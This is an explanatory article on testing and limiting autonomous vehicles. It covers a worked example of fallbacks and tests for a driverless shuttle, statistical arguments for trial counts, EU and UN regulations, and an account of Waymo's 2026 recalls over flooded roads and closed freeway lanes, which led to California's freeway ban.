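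Doubling the number of operators or halving the number of requests would remove most of that queue. Waymo chose to reduce requests, and is giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This is cheaper than keeping spare operators for a rare event, but it removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often operators corrected the cars, which Waymo hasn't published.

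Stopped vehicles can also trap one another. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes images from that Saturday that show some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately. An operator therefore needs a plan for the whole fleet, with enough stopping places for all vehicles and an order for releasing them.

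That plan has to work without a data connection. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a dependability cage that passes control to a remote safety operator when the vehicle reaches its limits. The paper compares the remote centre to an air traffic control tower responsible for one area. The concept assumes a fast, low-delay network that carries large amounts of sensor data. A power cut can disable both that network and the traffic lights, so remote control can't be the last fallback.

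### Matching the fallback to what still works

Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how well the car could still drive after a fault. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it could complete its trip under stricter limits and then return for repair. If the fault threatened its ability to drive, it pulled over. If part of the main driving system had failed, a secondary system slowed the car gradually while steering it clear of dangerous places such as junctions. If the whole main system had failed, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

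The ranking is sensible because each fallback requires less of the car than the one before, so a damaged car never has to attempt a manoeuvre it can't perform. Its weakness is that it considers only the state of the equipment. On 2 October 2023, the equipment was sound but the software's model of the scene was wrong. The shuttle's ranking therefore also has to account for how reliable its information about its surroundings is. After a possible collision, the shuttle should treat the area underneath it as unknown, even if every self-test passes.

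The choice of fallback also determines how much spare hardware a vehicle needs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) compares vehicles that must keep driving after a fault with vehicles that only need to stop. In the paper's model, a vehicle that keeps driving must retain 70% of its reference perception performance and 90% of its control performance, while one that only has to stop needs 50% and 80%.

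Ferreira and Fallahi applied this to an invented vehicle with 18 main components, including eight sensors. When the vehicle had to keep driving after sensor faults, it failed their test of sensor coverage in six cases. The worst case was measuring the relative speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed, because cameras and lidars measure speed less well and fog weakens both. They then tried all 32 combinations of "keep driving" and "only stop" for five kinds of sensor fault. The same hardware passed under four of them, including one where the vehicle only had to stop after losing its cameras, lidars or radars.

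Relaxing the requirement also made some hardware unnecessary. The best design saved 5.55% of the modelled lifetime cost by moving some of the rear lidar's functions to the front lidar. But Ferreira and Fallahi's cost model leaves out the costs of towing, interrupted trips and vehicles out of service, which rise when more faults end in a stop. It also leaves out the cost to people stuck behind the vehicle. All the inputs are invented, so neither the saving nor the pass results apply to a real vehicle. The more useful result is that a team has to choose its fallbacks before deciding which sensors it can omit.

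### Fallbacks for the example shuttle

The shuttle's team might mark lay-bys on its map, along with places where the shuttle must not stop, such as junctions and the ambulance entrance. The team could give a remote operator 20 s to answer while the shuttle waits in a traffic lane. Each shuttle would also store the location of its own assigned lay-by, in case the whole fleet has to stop while the network is down.

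| Situation | First action | If that is impossible or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are acceptable at a lower speed | Slow to that speed and continue | Stop in the next lay-by |
| Fog, rain or darkness is outside the envelope | Drive to the next lay-by at a speed the detection range supports | Stop in the lane, clear of junctions |
| One sensor has failed but a trusted range remains | Slow down and stop in the next lay-by | Stop in the lane, clear of junctions |
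| A traffic light is dark | Stop at the line, then cross as at a four-way stop | Ask the operator; after 20 s, take another street if one is open, otherwise wait at the line |
| No trusted range remains, or the brakes report a fault | Stop at once | Apply the separate emergency brake |
| The shuttle may have hit someone or something | Stop at once, stay there, and alert the operator and emergency services | Stay there until a person has checked underneath |
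| Many shuttles reach a limit together | Dispatcher assigns lay-bys and a release order | Each shuttle goes to the lay-by in its memory |

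## Testing whether the limits hold

The example shuttle now has an envelope, monitors and a list of fallbacks, but the team doesn't yet know whether they work. The test plan starts with the document, where a mistake takes an hour to correct, and leaves the public street until last because a mistake there could injure someone.

| Step | Pass | Failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the specification | Every limit has a number, a way to observe it and a fallback | Nobody and nothing observes a limit during the day | Whether the vehicle matches the document |
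| Test each threshold | The shuttle drives just inside the limit and at it, and falls back just outside | It drives on outside, or stops inside | Whether the threshold suits other kinds of fog or rain |
| Test combinations | The limits hold in every combination in the plan | Two permitted conditions together defeat detection or braking | Combinations and values outside the plan |
| Inject sensor faults | The shuttle detects the fault, or stays safe despite it | It drives faster than the remaining sensors can support | Faults nobody thought of |
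| Test the whole machine on a track | It stops with 2 m to spare and never without cause | It stops late, or for nothing | Behaviour among people who follow no script |
| Observe it in service | Clearances and alarm rates match the tests | Near misses occur that the tests did not predict | The rate of very rare crashes |

### From the document to the boundary

The shuttle's envelope forbids standing water, but staff check for it only before service begins. If a storm floods a dip in the road at noon, nobody will check until the next morning. A reviewer can find this gap without going near the vehicle, by asking how the team would observe each condition during service. The team could repeat the inspection after heavy rain.

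Boundary tests then check how the software behaves just inside, at and just outside each limit. The envelope requires a visibility reading of at least 60 m, so testers send the software readings of 61, 60 and 59 m. The software should allow driving at 61 and 60 m and start a fallback at 59 m. The 60 m reading catches errors such as coding the limit as "more than 60" instead of "at least 60".

The sensor needs its own test in a fog chamber, beside a more accurate instrument. Because the shuttle's sensor can read up to 20% too high, the thickest fog in which the shuttle may drive has a true optical range of 50 m, which the sensor reads as 60 m. In that fog, the shuttle must detect a dummy in dark clothing at 23 m or more. At a true range of 49 m, a sensor within its stated error can't read above 58.8 m, so the shuttle must not start.

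Testers should also thicken the fog while the shuttle is moving, since a vehicle that will not start in fog may still keep driving when fog thickens around it. They can then thin the fog to check that the shuttle waits for a steady reading above 85 m before it speeds up.

A system that passes tests at the edge of its operating envelope may still fail well inside it. Sun glare, for example, tends to be worst on clear days, when the visibility reading is high.

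### Why nobody can test every combination

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of test scenario. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, for example a walking speed of 1 to 4 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so testers can run it.

Suppose the shuttle's team varies eight attributes in one scenario: rain, visibility, light, air temperature, street, number of people nearby, passenger load and sensor condition. With four values for each, there are $4^8$ = 65,536 concrete scenarios. At ten minutes per run on a track, the full set would take almost four years of eight-hour days, and adding a ninth attribute with four values would increase that to about fifteen years.

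Coverage is the share of a stated list that the tests have exercised. In pairwise testing, the list contains every combination of values for each pair of attributes, which makes it much shorter than a list of full combinations. Eight attributes with four values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations, so the list has 448 entries. Each run covers 28 entries, so at least 16 runs are necessary. A standard design called an orthogonal array covers every entry exactly twice in 32 runs, which take less than a day on the track.

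The team could then report 100% pairwise coverage after running about 0.05% of the full set. Suppose the envelope permits a combination of 2.5 mm/h rain, 20 lux light and a group of 30 people, and the pedestrian detector fails only when all three occur together. There are 3,584 three-way combinations of values, and 32 runs can include at most half of them, so they could miss this failure. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 64 runs, and a known design covers them in 256. Any of these plans can miss a defect that appears only between two chosen values or depends on something missing from the list.

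The team has to generate a test plan without the forbidden combinations and check separately that the shuttle refuses to drive in them. The envelope rules out any two of heavier rain, visibility below 1 km and light below 20 lux. Suppose the team tests rain at 0, 1, 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h; visibility at 60 m, 500 m, 1 km and 5 km; and light at 5, 20, 200 and 2,000 lux. Five pairs of values are then forbidden, and up to ten of the 32 runs would contain one if the plan didn't exclude them. The shuttle should refuse to drive in those runs, which would leave their other pairs untested.

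After the pairwise runs, it makes sense to search near weak spots. Cheng and colleagues used their collision monitor's errors to choose the next simulations. With the same simulation budget, this beat random choice and a search for collisions by up to 13.2 points on the F1 score for dangerous moments that the monitor had previously missed. F1 combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that are right. The team can't estimate a failure rate from these runs because it chose them for being difficult.

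### Injecting sensor faults

Waiting for a lidar to fail naturally would take months, so testers create the faults themselves. They can alter the sensor data before it reaches the perception software, or the list of objects that the software passes to the controller.

| Fault | How testers create it | Why the shuttle may miss it | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Cut the lidar's data connection | The software may keep using the last scan | It excludes the lidar and slows to the camera's limit |
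| Delayed data | Hold every scan back by 0.3 s | Each scan is correct but old, so at 40 km/h a parked car seems 3.3 m too far away | It rejects scans that are too old |
| Frozen data | Repeat one scan | At a bus stop, a repeated scan looks like a quiet street | It detects the fault before moving off |
| Biased data | Add a fixed or slowly growing error to every distance | The scene remains consistent | It detects the error before the 2 m margin is used up |
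| Plausible but wrong data | Delete a pedestrian from the scan and fill in the pavement behind | The lidar's self-tests find nothing wrong | It brakes on the camera's report |

Testers learn more by increasing a sensor error in small steps until a check catches it than by starting with a large one. If they add 5 m to every lidar distance, the shuttle's checks will probably catch the error at once. If the checks catch only errors above 1.5 m, the largest undetected error leaves 0.5 m of the margin. The shuttle still passes, but nobody should use that half metre for anything else.

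Faults with a shared cause need their own tests because the shuttle's main defence is to compare the camera with the lidar. Suppose a clock fault delays both by 0.3 s. Their readings still match, and the shuttle hits a stationary obstacle at about 12 km/h. Only an independent reference, such as a separate clock, can reveal the delay. Testers should also cut a power supply that both sensors use, twist the bracket that holds them, and put them in fog together. Choosing pairs of camera and lidar faults by their cause, rather than testing all 25 combinations of five faults each, directs more of the effort to realistic failures.

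*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that adds faults to sensor data for such tests. It has 41 fault routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity. Testers can schedule faults in bursts and repeat them exactly. The software labels every altered frame, so testers can count how many faults a monitor caught. The researchers sort faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, and they note that earlier tools had little support for combined faults.

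Their examples show altered images and scans from an existing driving dataset, but don't measure how a vehicle responds. Recorded data can't fully show that, because the recording continues unchanged even if the shuttle brakes. Replaying faults on recorded data is therefore a good test of fault detection, but testing the fallback needs a simulator or a real vehicle.

### What injected faults did at a simulated junction

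*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) measured how faults affect collisions. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five other vehicles, which had the right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. The faults altered the information passing from perception to control, so the method doesn't depend on a particular sensor. The study included 8,695 crossings without added faults and 9,661 with the fault software switched on, at fault probabilities of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%.

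| Injected fault | What changed | Odds of a collision compared with no added fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real vehicle disappeared | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | Vehicles disappeared within a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 times |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A vehicle appeared that did not exist | 2.23 times |
| Delay | Information arrived 0.29 or 0.58 s late | 1.81 times |
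| Distance error | Distances to the junction were wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

Across all fault types, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high as in the baseline, and the average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 m. The car collided in roughly 1% of the baseline runs, so the researchers needed the baseline to separate the effect of the faults from the car's ordinary mistakes.

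The ratios probably understate how dangerous a fault is when it is definitely present. In half of the fault conditions, the software determined once, at the start of each run, whether the fault would occur. Averaged over the five fault probabilities, about 82% of those runs should have had no fault, or roughly four in ten of all runs in the fault group.

The ratios may not fall in the same order elsewhere either, because the study used one kind of junction and a deliberately simple controller. A distance error could matter much more when a car is following another in the same lane. The shuttle's team could copy the method for its own streets, but it would also need to add faults to the raw sensor data, because altering the object list bypasses every check on the sensors.

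### Simulation and the test track

A simulator can run thousands of near-collisions overnight without hurting anyone, but its results are useful only if they match what the real shuttle does. To check this, the team runs the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on the real shuttle, then compares the results in stages. It checks whether simulated fog shortens the lidar's range as much as the fog chamber does, whether the simulated shuttle brakes like the real one, and whether both pass and fail the same tests. The team must use scenarios that nobody used to tune the simulator.

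Suppose the team compares 40 scenarios, and the simulated shuttle stops in up to 0.9 m less distance than the real one. The team can then count a simulated run as a pass only if at least 2.9 m remain. If the two versions agree on passing or failing in 38 of the 40 scenarios, the agreement is 95%. But if the real shuttle failed four times and the simulated one failed in only two of those cases, the simulator missed half of the failures. The comparison covers only the conditions on the track, so good agreement on dry asphalt is no evidence that the simulator is accurate on standing water.

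Track tests include everything the simulator may have left out, such as real delays in the wiring and brakes. The team should measure those delays from outside the system, as NIST did for its robot arm. In a typical run, the fully loaded shuttle drives towards a soft dummy at 40 km/h. Some runs also cut the lidar's data when the dummy is 40 m ahead. Many runs should have no dummy or fault, to show whether the shuttle stops unnecessarily.

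Service observation starts with a trained attendant on board. The team logs the clearance left after every stop and the conditions during each minute of driving. If 10% of those minutes fall in combinations of conditions that no test covered, the test plan needs more runs in those combinations, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### How many trials are enough

If the shuttle fails a test with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the team needs

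$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad n \geq \frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a limit fails in less than 1% of trials, a team needs about 300 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 passes in a row would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 625 eight-hour days at ten minutes per trial.

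If one trial fails, the team can still claim a 1% failure rate, but it needs about 475 trials instead of 300 and must have decided in advance to allow one failure. If the team changes the software to fix the failure, it must restart the count.

Trials are rarely independent. Suppose the team makes 30 runs on each of ten mornings. If the morning's weather largely decides the result, the 300 runs are worth little more than ten trials, and ten passes only support a failure rate below 26%. With a weaker correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same morning, the 300 runs are worth about

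$$\frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.1} \approx 77$$

independent trials, which support a rate below about 4%. The team can't estimate that correlation from an unbroken series of passes, because every result is the same. It can reduce the problem by changing the weather, dummy, clothing, street and vehicle as often as possible. In a simulator that gives identical results for identical inputs, repeating one scenario 300 times counts as a single trial.

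The claim also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. For example, three hundred passes at noon in clear weather cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in fog at dusk.

### Counting needless stops

A shuttle can pass every collision test by stopping too often, so each test for missed hazards needs a companion test with no hazard. If the shuttle brakes hard in six of 300 clear approaches, its needless-stop rate is 2%. At that rate, a shuttle that passes 400 people at the kerb each day could make eight needless hard stops.

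The team must measure the rates of missed hazards and needless stops with the same software and thresholds. Otherwise it could report missed hazards from a sensitive setting and needless stops from a tolerant one, a combination no shuttle would achieve. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate of 5%. NHTSA's questions to Tesla also cover both kinds of error.

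Nascimento and colleagues' results show that false detections can also cause crashes, since phantom vehicles more than doubled the odds of a collision. But their dataset does not measure needless waiting. If the car never found a safe gap and stood still until the run ended, that run would count as collision-free.

The EU's tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, deal with this better. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the car must stop for an obstacle that testers put in its path and continue after they remove it. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to leave its envelope, it may carry on once the system confirms that it is still inside. The shuttle's team could test this by briefly shifting the measured position over the geofence. To pass, the shuttle should ignore a jump that the other evidence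 contradicts, but it must still stop when it actually crosses the inner line.

### Joining the results in a safety case

Each test report covers one part or one condition, so the reports alone don't show whether the shuttle is safe. A safety case combines them into a structured argument, under stated assumptions. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a level of safety.

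For the claim that the shuttle will not hit a pedestrian standing in its path in fog, part of the argument might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It detects the pedestrian at 23 m in any permitted fog | Fog-chamber runs | Fog on the route resembles fog in the chamber |
| It brakes at 4 m/s² | Braking tests on a wet road with a full load | Mechanics keep the brakes in that condition |
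| It slows in time when fog thickens | Boundary tests while moving | Fog thickens by no more than 4 m per second |
| It stays safe if one sensor fails | Fault injection | Real faults resemble the injected ones |

Writing the argument out shows how the uncertainties add up. Suppose the team tests each of the four claims in 300 independent trials and sees no failures. It can then be 95% confident that each claim fails less than about 1% of the time. The shuttle can hit the pedestrian if any one claim is false, so the team can guarantee only 80% confidence that the combined failure rate is below about 4%.

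For each claim, developers can define a performance indicator, a quantity they measure in operation to check whether the assumptions still hold, as Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*. For the fog claim, the shuttle can log how fast visibility falls. Missed pedestrians are harder to measure because the vehicle usually has no record of them. Schubert and colleagues suggest substitutes such as the detector's uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed. These can indicate when misses are more likely, but they don't measure how many occur.

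The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so someone independent should look for ways the main claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, if every dummy in the fog chamber was standing, the case contains no evidence about a person in a wheelchair.

### What EU and UN rules ask manufacturers to prove

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is in force, in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026. It covers driverless vehicles on fixed routes, in defined areas and in car parks, so it would apply to a shuttle like the one in the example. Manufacturers must pass tests and document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Their scenarios must include ordinary traffic, critical situations such as heavy rain or glare, and component failures. Authorities also assess the manufacturer's safety management and simulation results, and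 they receive data from vehicles in service.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Testing alone can hardly show that a vehicle meets this standard. If buses with drivers injured someone once per million kilometres, one shuttle driving 200 km a day would need 41 years without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from documents about design and management.

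The 2026 amendment is more specific, but only for valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Testers cover a sensor, cut a sensor's data connection, interrupt the radio link, and place objects with low contrast or unusual reflectivity in the car's path. They also put the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight types of location, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps.

These tests include missing data and blocked views, but not delayed, frozen or biased data. The approval authority can demand further scenarios and sets the pass and fail criteria. The annex doesn't specify how many times to repeat each test, and a single pass is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Its definition of the smallest relevant object is also rather circular: the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so an authority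 should first ask whether it is small enough to represent a toddler.

The UN has two parallel instruments on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 24 June 2026 as the adoption date of No. 26. That regulation is a template that binds no country until the country writes it into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. No. 185 would bind the countries that apply it. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but according to the United Nations treaty notice, No. 185 can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

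The global regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and validation through simulation, track tests and real-road driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News reports that simulators and other test environments must also meet credibility criteria. In a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

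That approach can accommodate new designs and gives manufacturers less opportunity to tune a vehicle to a known test, but it leaves each authority to decide how much evidence is enough. A guidance document on evidence was still a draft when the working group scheduled it for its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Without settled guidance, one authority could accept 300 fog-chamber runs for the shuttle while another asks for 30,000.

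## Changing the envelope in service

The shuttle's test results apply only to the versions of the envelope and software that were tested. Once the shuttle carries passengers, its team will want to add streets and conditions to the envelope, and will sometimes have to remove some within minutes. Because a mistaken addition is far more dangerous than a mistaken removal, the team should require evidence before widening the envelope but be able to narrow it as soon as they suspect a problem.

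### Widening in stages

The shuttle's envelope forbids driving in rain above 2.5 mm/h when light is below 20 lux, a combination the team had not tested. Suppose track tests now support driving in these conditions at up to 30 km/h. The team could first allow it for one shuttle with an attendant on board, then for all shuttles with attendants on board, and finally for all shuttles without attendants.

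It is better to define each stage by the number of trips in the new condition than by calendar time, because a four-week stage could fall in a dry month and include no relevant trips. If it rains that hard after dark for six hours a month and a shuttle makes two trips an hour, it makes 12 relevant trips a month and needs just over two years to reach 300. Five shuttles would need five months, although trips on the same wet evening are not independent. If the required number would take too long to reach, more of the work should be done on the track.

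A wider envelope may also need a permit. In California, Waymo needed approval from two state agencies to extend its driverless taxi service. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operational design domain on 21 November 2025. The approval added parts of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and a new vehicle called the Ojai. The California Public Utilities Commission also had to approve a revised passenger safety plan, which it did almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*. Waymo had hoped to welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

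A company can also operate more narrowly than its permits allow. Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025 after working with the highway police in California and Arizona (eWeek, *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*). A year later, it offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

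### Who may decide

For the shuttle, the authority to make a change could depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do:

| Change | Who may decide | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or restrict at once | Attendant, remote operator, dispatcher, police or fire officer | One credible report |
| Keep the restriction | Safety committee, within a day | The vehicle's log and a search for similar events |
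| Accept a repair | Engineers and a reviewer from outside their team | Tests that the old software fails and the new software passes |
| Lift the restriction | Safety board, and the regulator if it imposed the restriction | Tests of the repair, including variants of the original event |
| Widen the envelope | Safety board and the permit authority | Full evidence and a plan for staged release |

The manager who loses revenue while a street is closed to the shuttle should not be the person who reopens it.

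California already lets people outside the company change part of a fleet's operating envelope. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A shuttle at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in that time, so an officer at a fire would still have to stop the nearest vehicles by hand.

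At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee imposes restrictions, and a Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. Recalled robotaxis rarely have to go to a garage. US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even after repairing it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Every car affected by that 2025 recall had received new software months earlier. The filing still gives outsiders a dated account of what went wrong and what the company changed.

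### A car that detected the flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its fleet at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. On 24 April, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

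The perception software had recognised the hazard, but the car had slowed down and driven into the water anyway. The restriction kept cars away from roads where a flood was likely, but it did not correct this fault. A car that met deep water on a dry day, for instance from a burst water main, would presumably still have driven in.

In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA called the restriction an interim remedy. The agency marked the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing, as "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

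About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes this to extreme weather and to problems with cars driving into flooded areas, so the April restrictions had apparently not kept every car out of the water. Suspending service in all four cities was a much broader restriction, but it no longer depended on predicting which roads would flood.

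### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with road works than with floods. The dates in the table come from the recall reports and, for the later events, from news accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes or work zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New freeway limits from 19 May; new software from 16 June; freeway trips again from 25 June |
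| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | A narrower scope of operation from 6 November |
| 9 November | Three | California's freeway ban on 11 November; Waymo then left all US freeways |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that closed the ramps to planned work zones. Waymo limited its freeway driving until it had put in place what NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes as "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures. The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and entered the work zones by driving between the cones that marked off the next lane. Waymo says the software either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or did not recognise the work zone. Better information about closed ramps would help in cases like Phoenix, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a car already on the freeway from changing into a closed lane.

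This time Waymo paused freeway trips and repaired the software. NHTSA again treated the restriction as temporary in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The new software was supposed to recognise freeway work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more in such cases. It resumed freeway trips nine days after it began installing the software.

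Waymo cars then began entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the counts from the documents for recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 driverless Waymo vehicles. The DMV's dates overlap with those in the documents. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These are presumably among the eight counted in the recall documents. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The police may do this to clear debris, so a car that gets past them can reach a road that workers believe is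 empty.

### Why the restriction of 6 November fell short

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo changed its scope of operation on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove through coned-off sections. This kind of restriction keeps cars away from only the closures it covers. A car that meets any other closure is as likely to enter it as before, because its software has not changed.

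The closures that remain may also be harder to recognise. Suppose a fleet meets 100 closures a month. The road authority announces 90 of them in advance, and cars enter three of those. Cars also enter two of the ten unannounced closures, which may have fewer signs and hastily placed cones. If the operator avoids every announced closure, its cars meet 90% fewer closures, but the number they enter falls by only 60%, from five a month to two. To avoid entering those two, the cars have to recognise a closure on arrival.

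Waymo has not published which closures the November restriction covered, so it isn't clear whether the cars met an unlisted closure, the list was wrong, or the restriction was too weak. The three entries don't prove that the restriction had no effect. At the rate from 1 October to 6 November, one would expect about 0.6 entries in three days. Three is well above that, but if all three cars met the same closure, the entries are closer to one event than to three.

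Cars in a fleet share software and maps, so they tend to make the same mistake at the same place. Of the 24 entries in the table, 18 happened on four days (19 April, 18 May, 5 November and 9 November). If the cars on each of those days met the same closure, and a dispatcher had closed that stretch to the whole fleet after the first entry, the fleet could have avoided up to 14 entries. The number would depend on how soon the other cars arrived after the first. A fleet operator should therefore react to one entry within minutes, even if a committee needs until the next day to understand it.

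California's ban was easier to enforce than the November restriction because a freeway stays in the same place on the map, while a closure may last one night. Keeping cars off freeways also keeps them out of closed freeway lanes, but they can still meet road works on ordinary streets, and the ban doesn't help them recognise those.

### Waymo's position and the state's

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events behind recall 26E086. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company called its November filings, which also included the hand-signal recall, "standard steps" in its safety approach. Potter reports that it described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also points to its published comparison with human drivers, in which its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that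 cause injuries.

These are the company's own figures, but outside evidence gives some support to the general trend. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company had put more cars on the road.

The comparison with human drivers doesn't address the DMV's concern, because an average over all trips includes very few miles inside work zones. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous to road workers in a work zone. Eleven entries without a collision don't show that entering is safe either. Even if the entries were independent, they would be statistically compatible with a collision in up to 24% of entries, and they are weaker evidence than that because several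 happened together.

The California DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, calling the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban applies to Waymo's permits for passenger service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November.

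Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026) but continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel. To get the ban lifted, it has to give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has not published a required number of tests or a permitted failure rate. According to Rivers, as of 30 November Waymo had no final remedy for recall 26E086 and had not resumed freeway trips.

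Koopman welcomed the ban, telling The New York Times that it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He also pointed out that it hurts Waymo, because airport trips depend heavily on freeways.

### Whether narrowing is a remedy

The main argument for narrowing the envelope is that it is fast. Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall within a day, while the software remedy for work zones was first installed four weeks after the Bay Area entries. A restriction is also easy to reverse, and unlike a change to a learned controller, it can't make the vehicle worse at something else.

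Software repairs can fail too. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 because some had moved off while a school bus was still stopped with its red lights flashing. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether that update had failed. Most of the violations in question came after Waymo reported installing it. An engineer who is unsure of a repair has good reason to keep the restriction even after the repair is installed.

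The objection is that a restriction can hide a defect. If no Waymo car uses a freeway in December, none will enter a closed freeway lane that month, even if the software would still make that mistake. Incidents stop on the first day, which removes some of the pressure to finish the repair. The company also stops collecting driverless experience of the situation it needs to understand. Tests with staff at the wheel replace only part of that experience, because a few test cars encounter far fewer closures than a fleet does.

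Narrowing the envelope can also move risk elsewhere, such as from freeways to city streets. Take invented rates of 0.2 injury crashes per million km on freeways and 0.6 on city streets. A 20 km trip by freeway then has a risk of 4 in a million, while a 16 km trip by street has a risk of 9.6 in a million. A full comparison would also count the greater severity of freeway crashes and the danger to road workers. But a regulator who looks only at the closed lanes would miss the additional risk to pedestrians on the streets.

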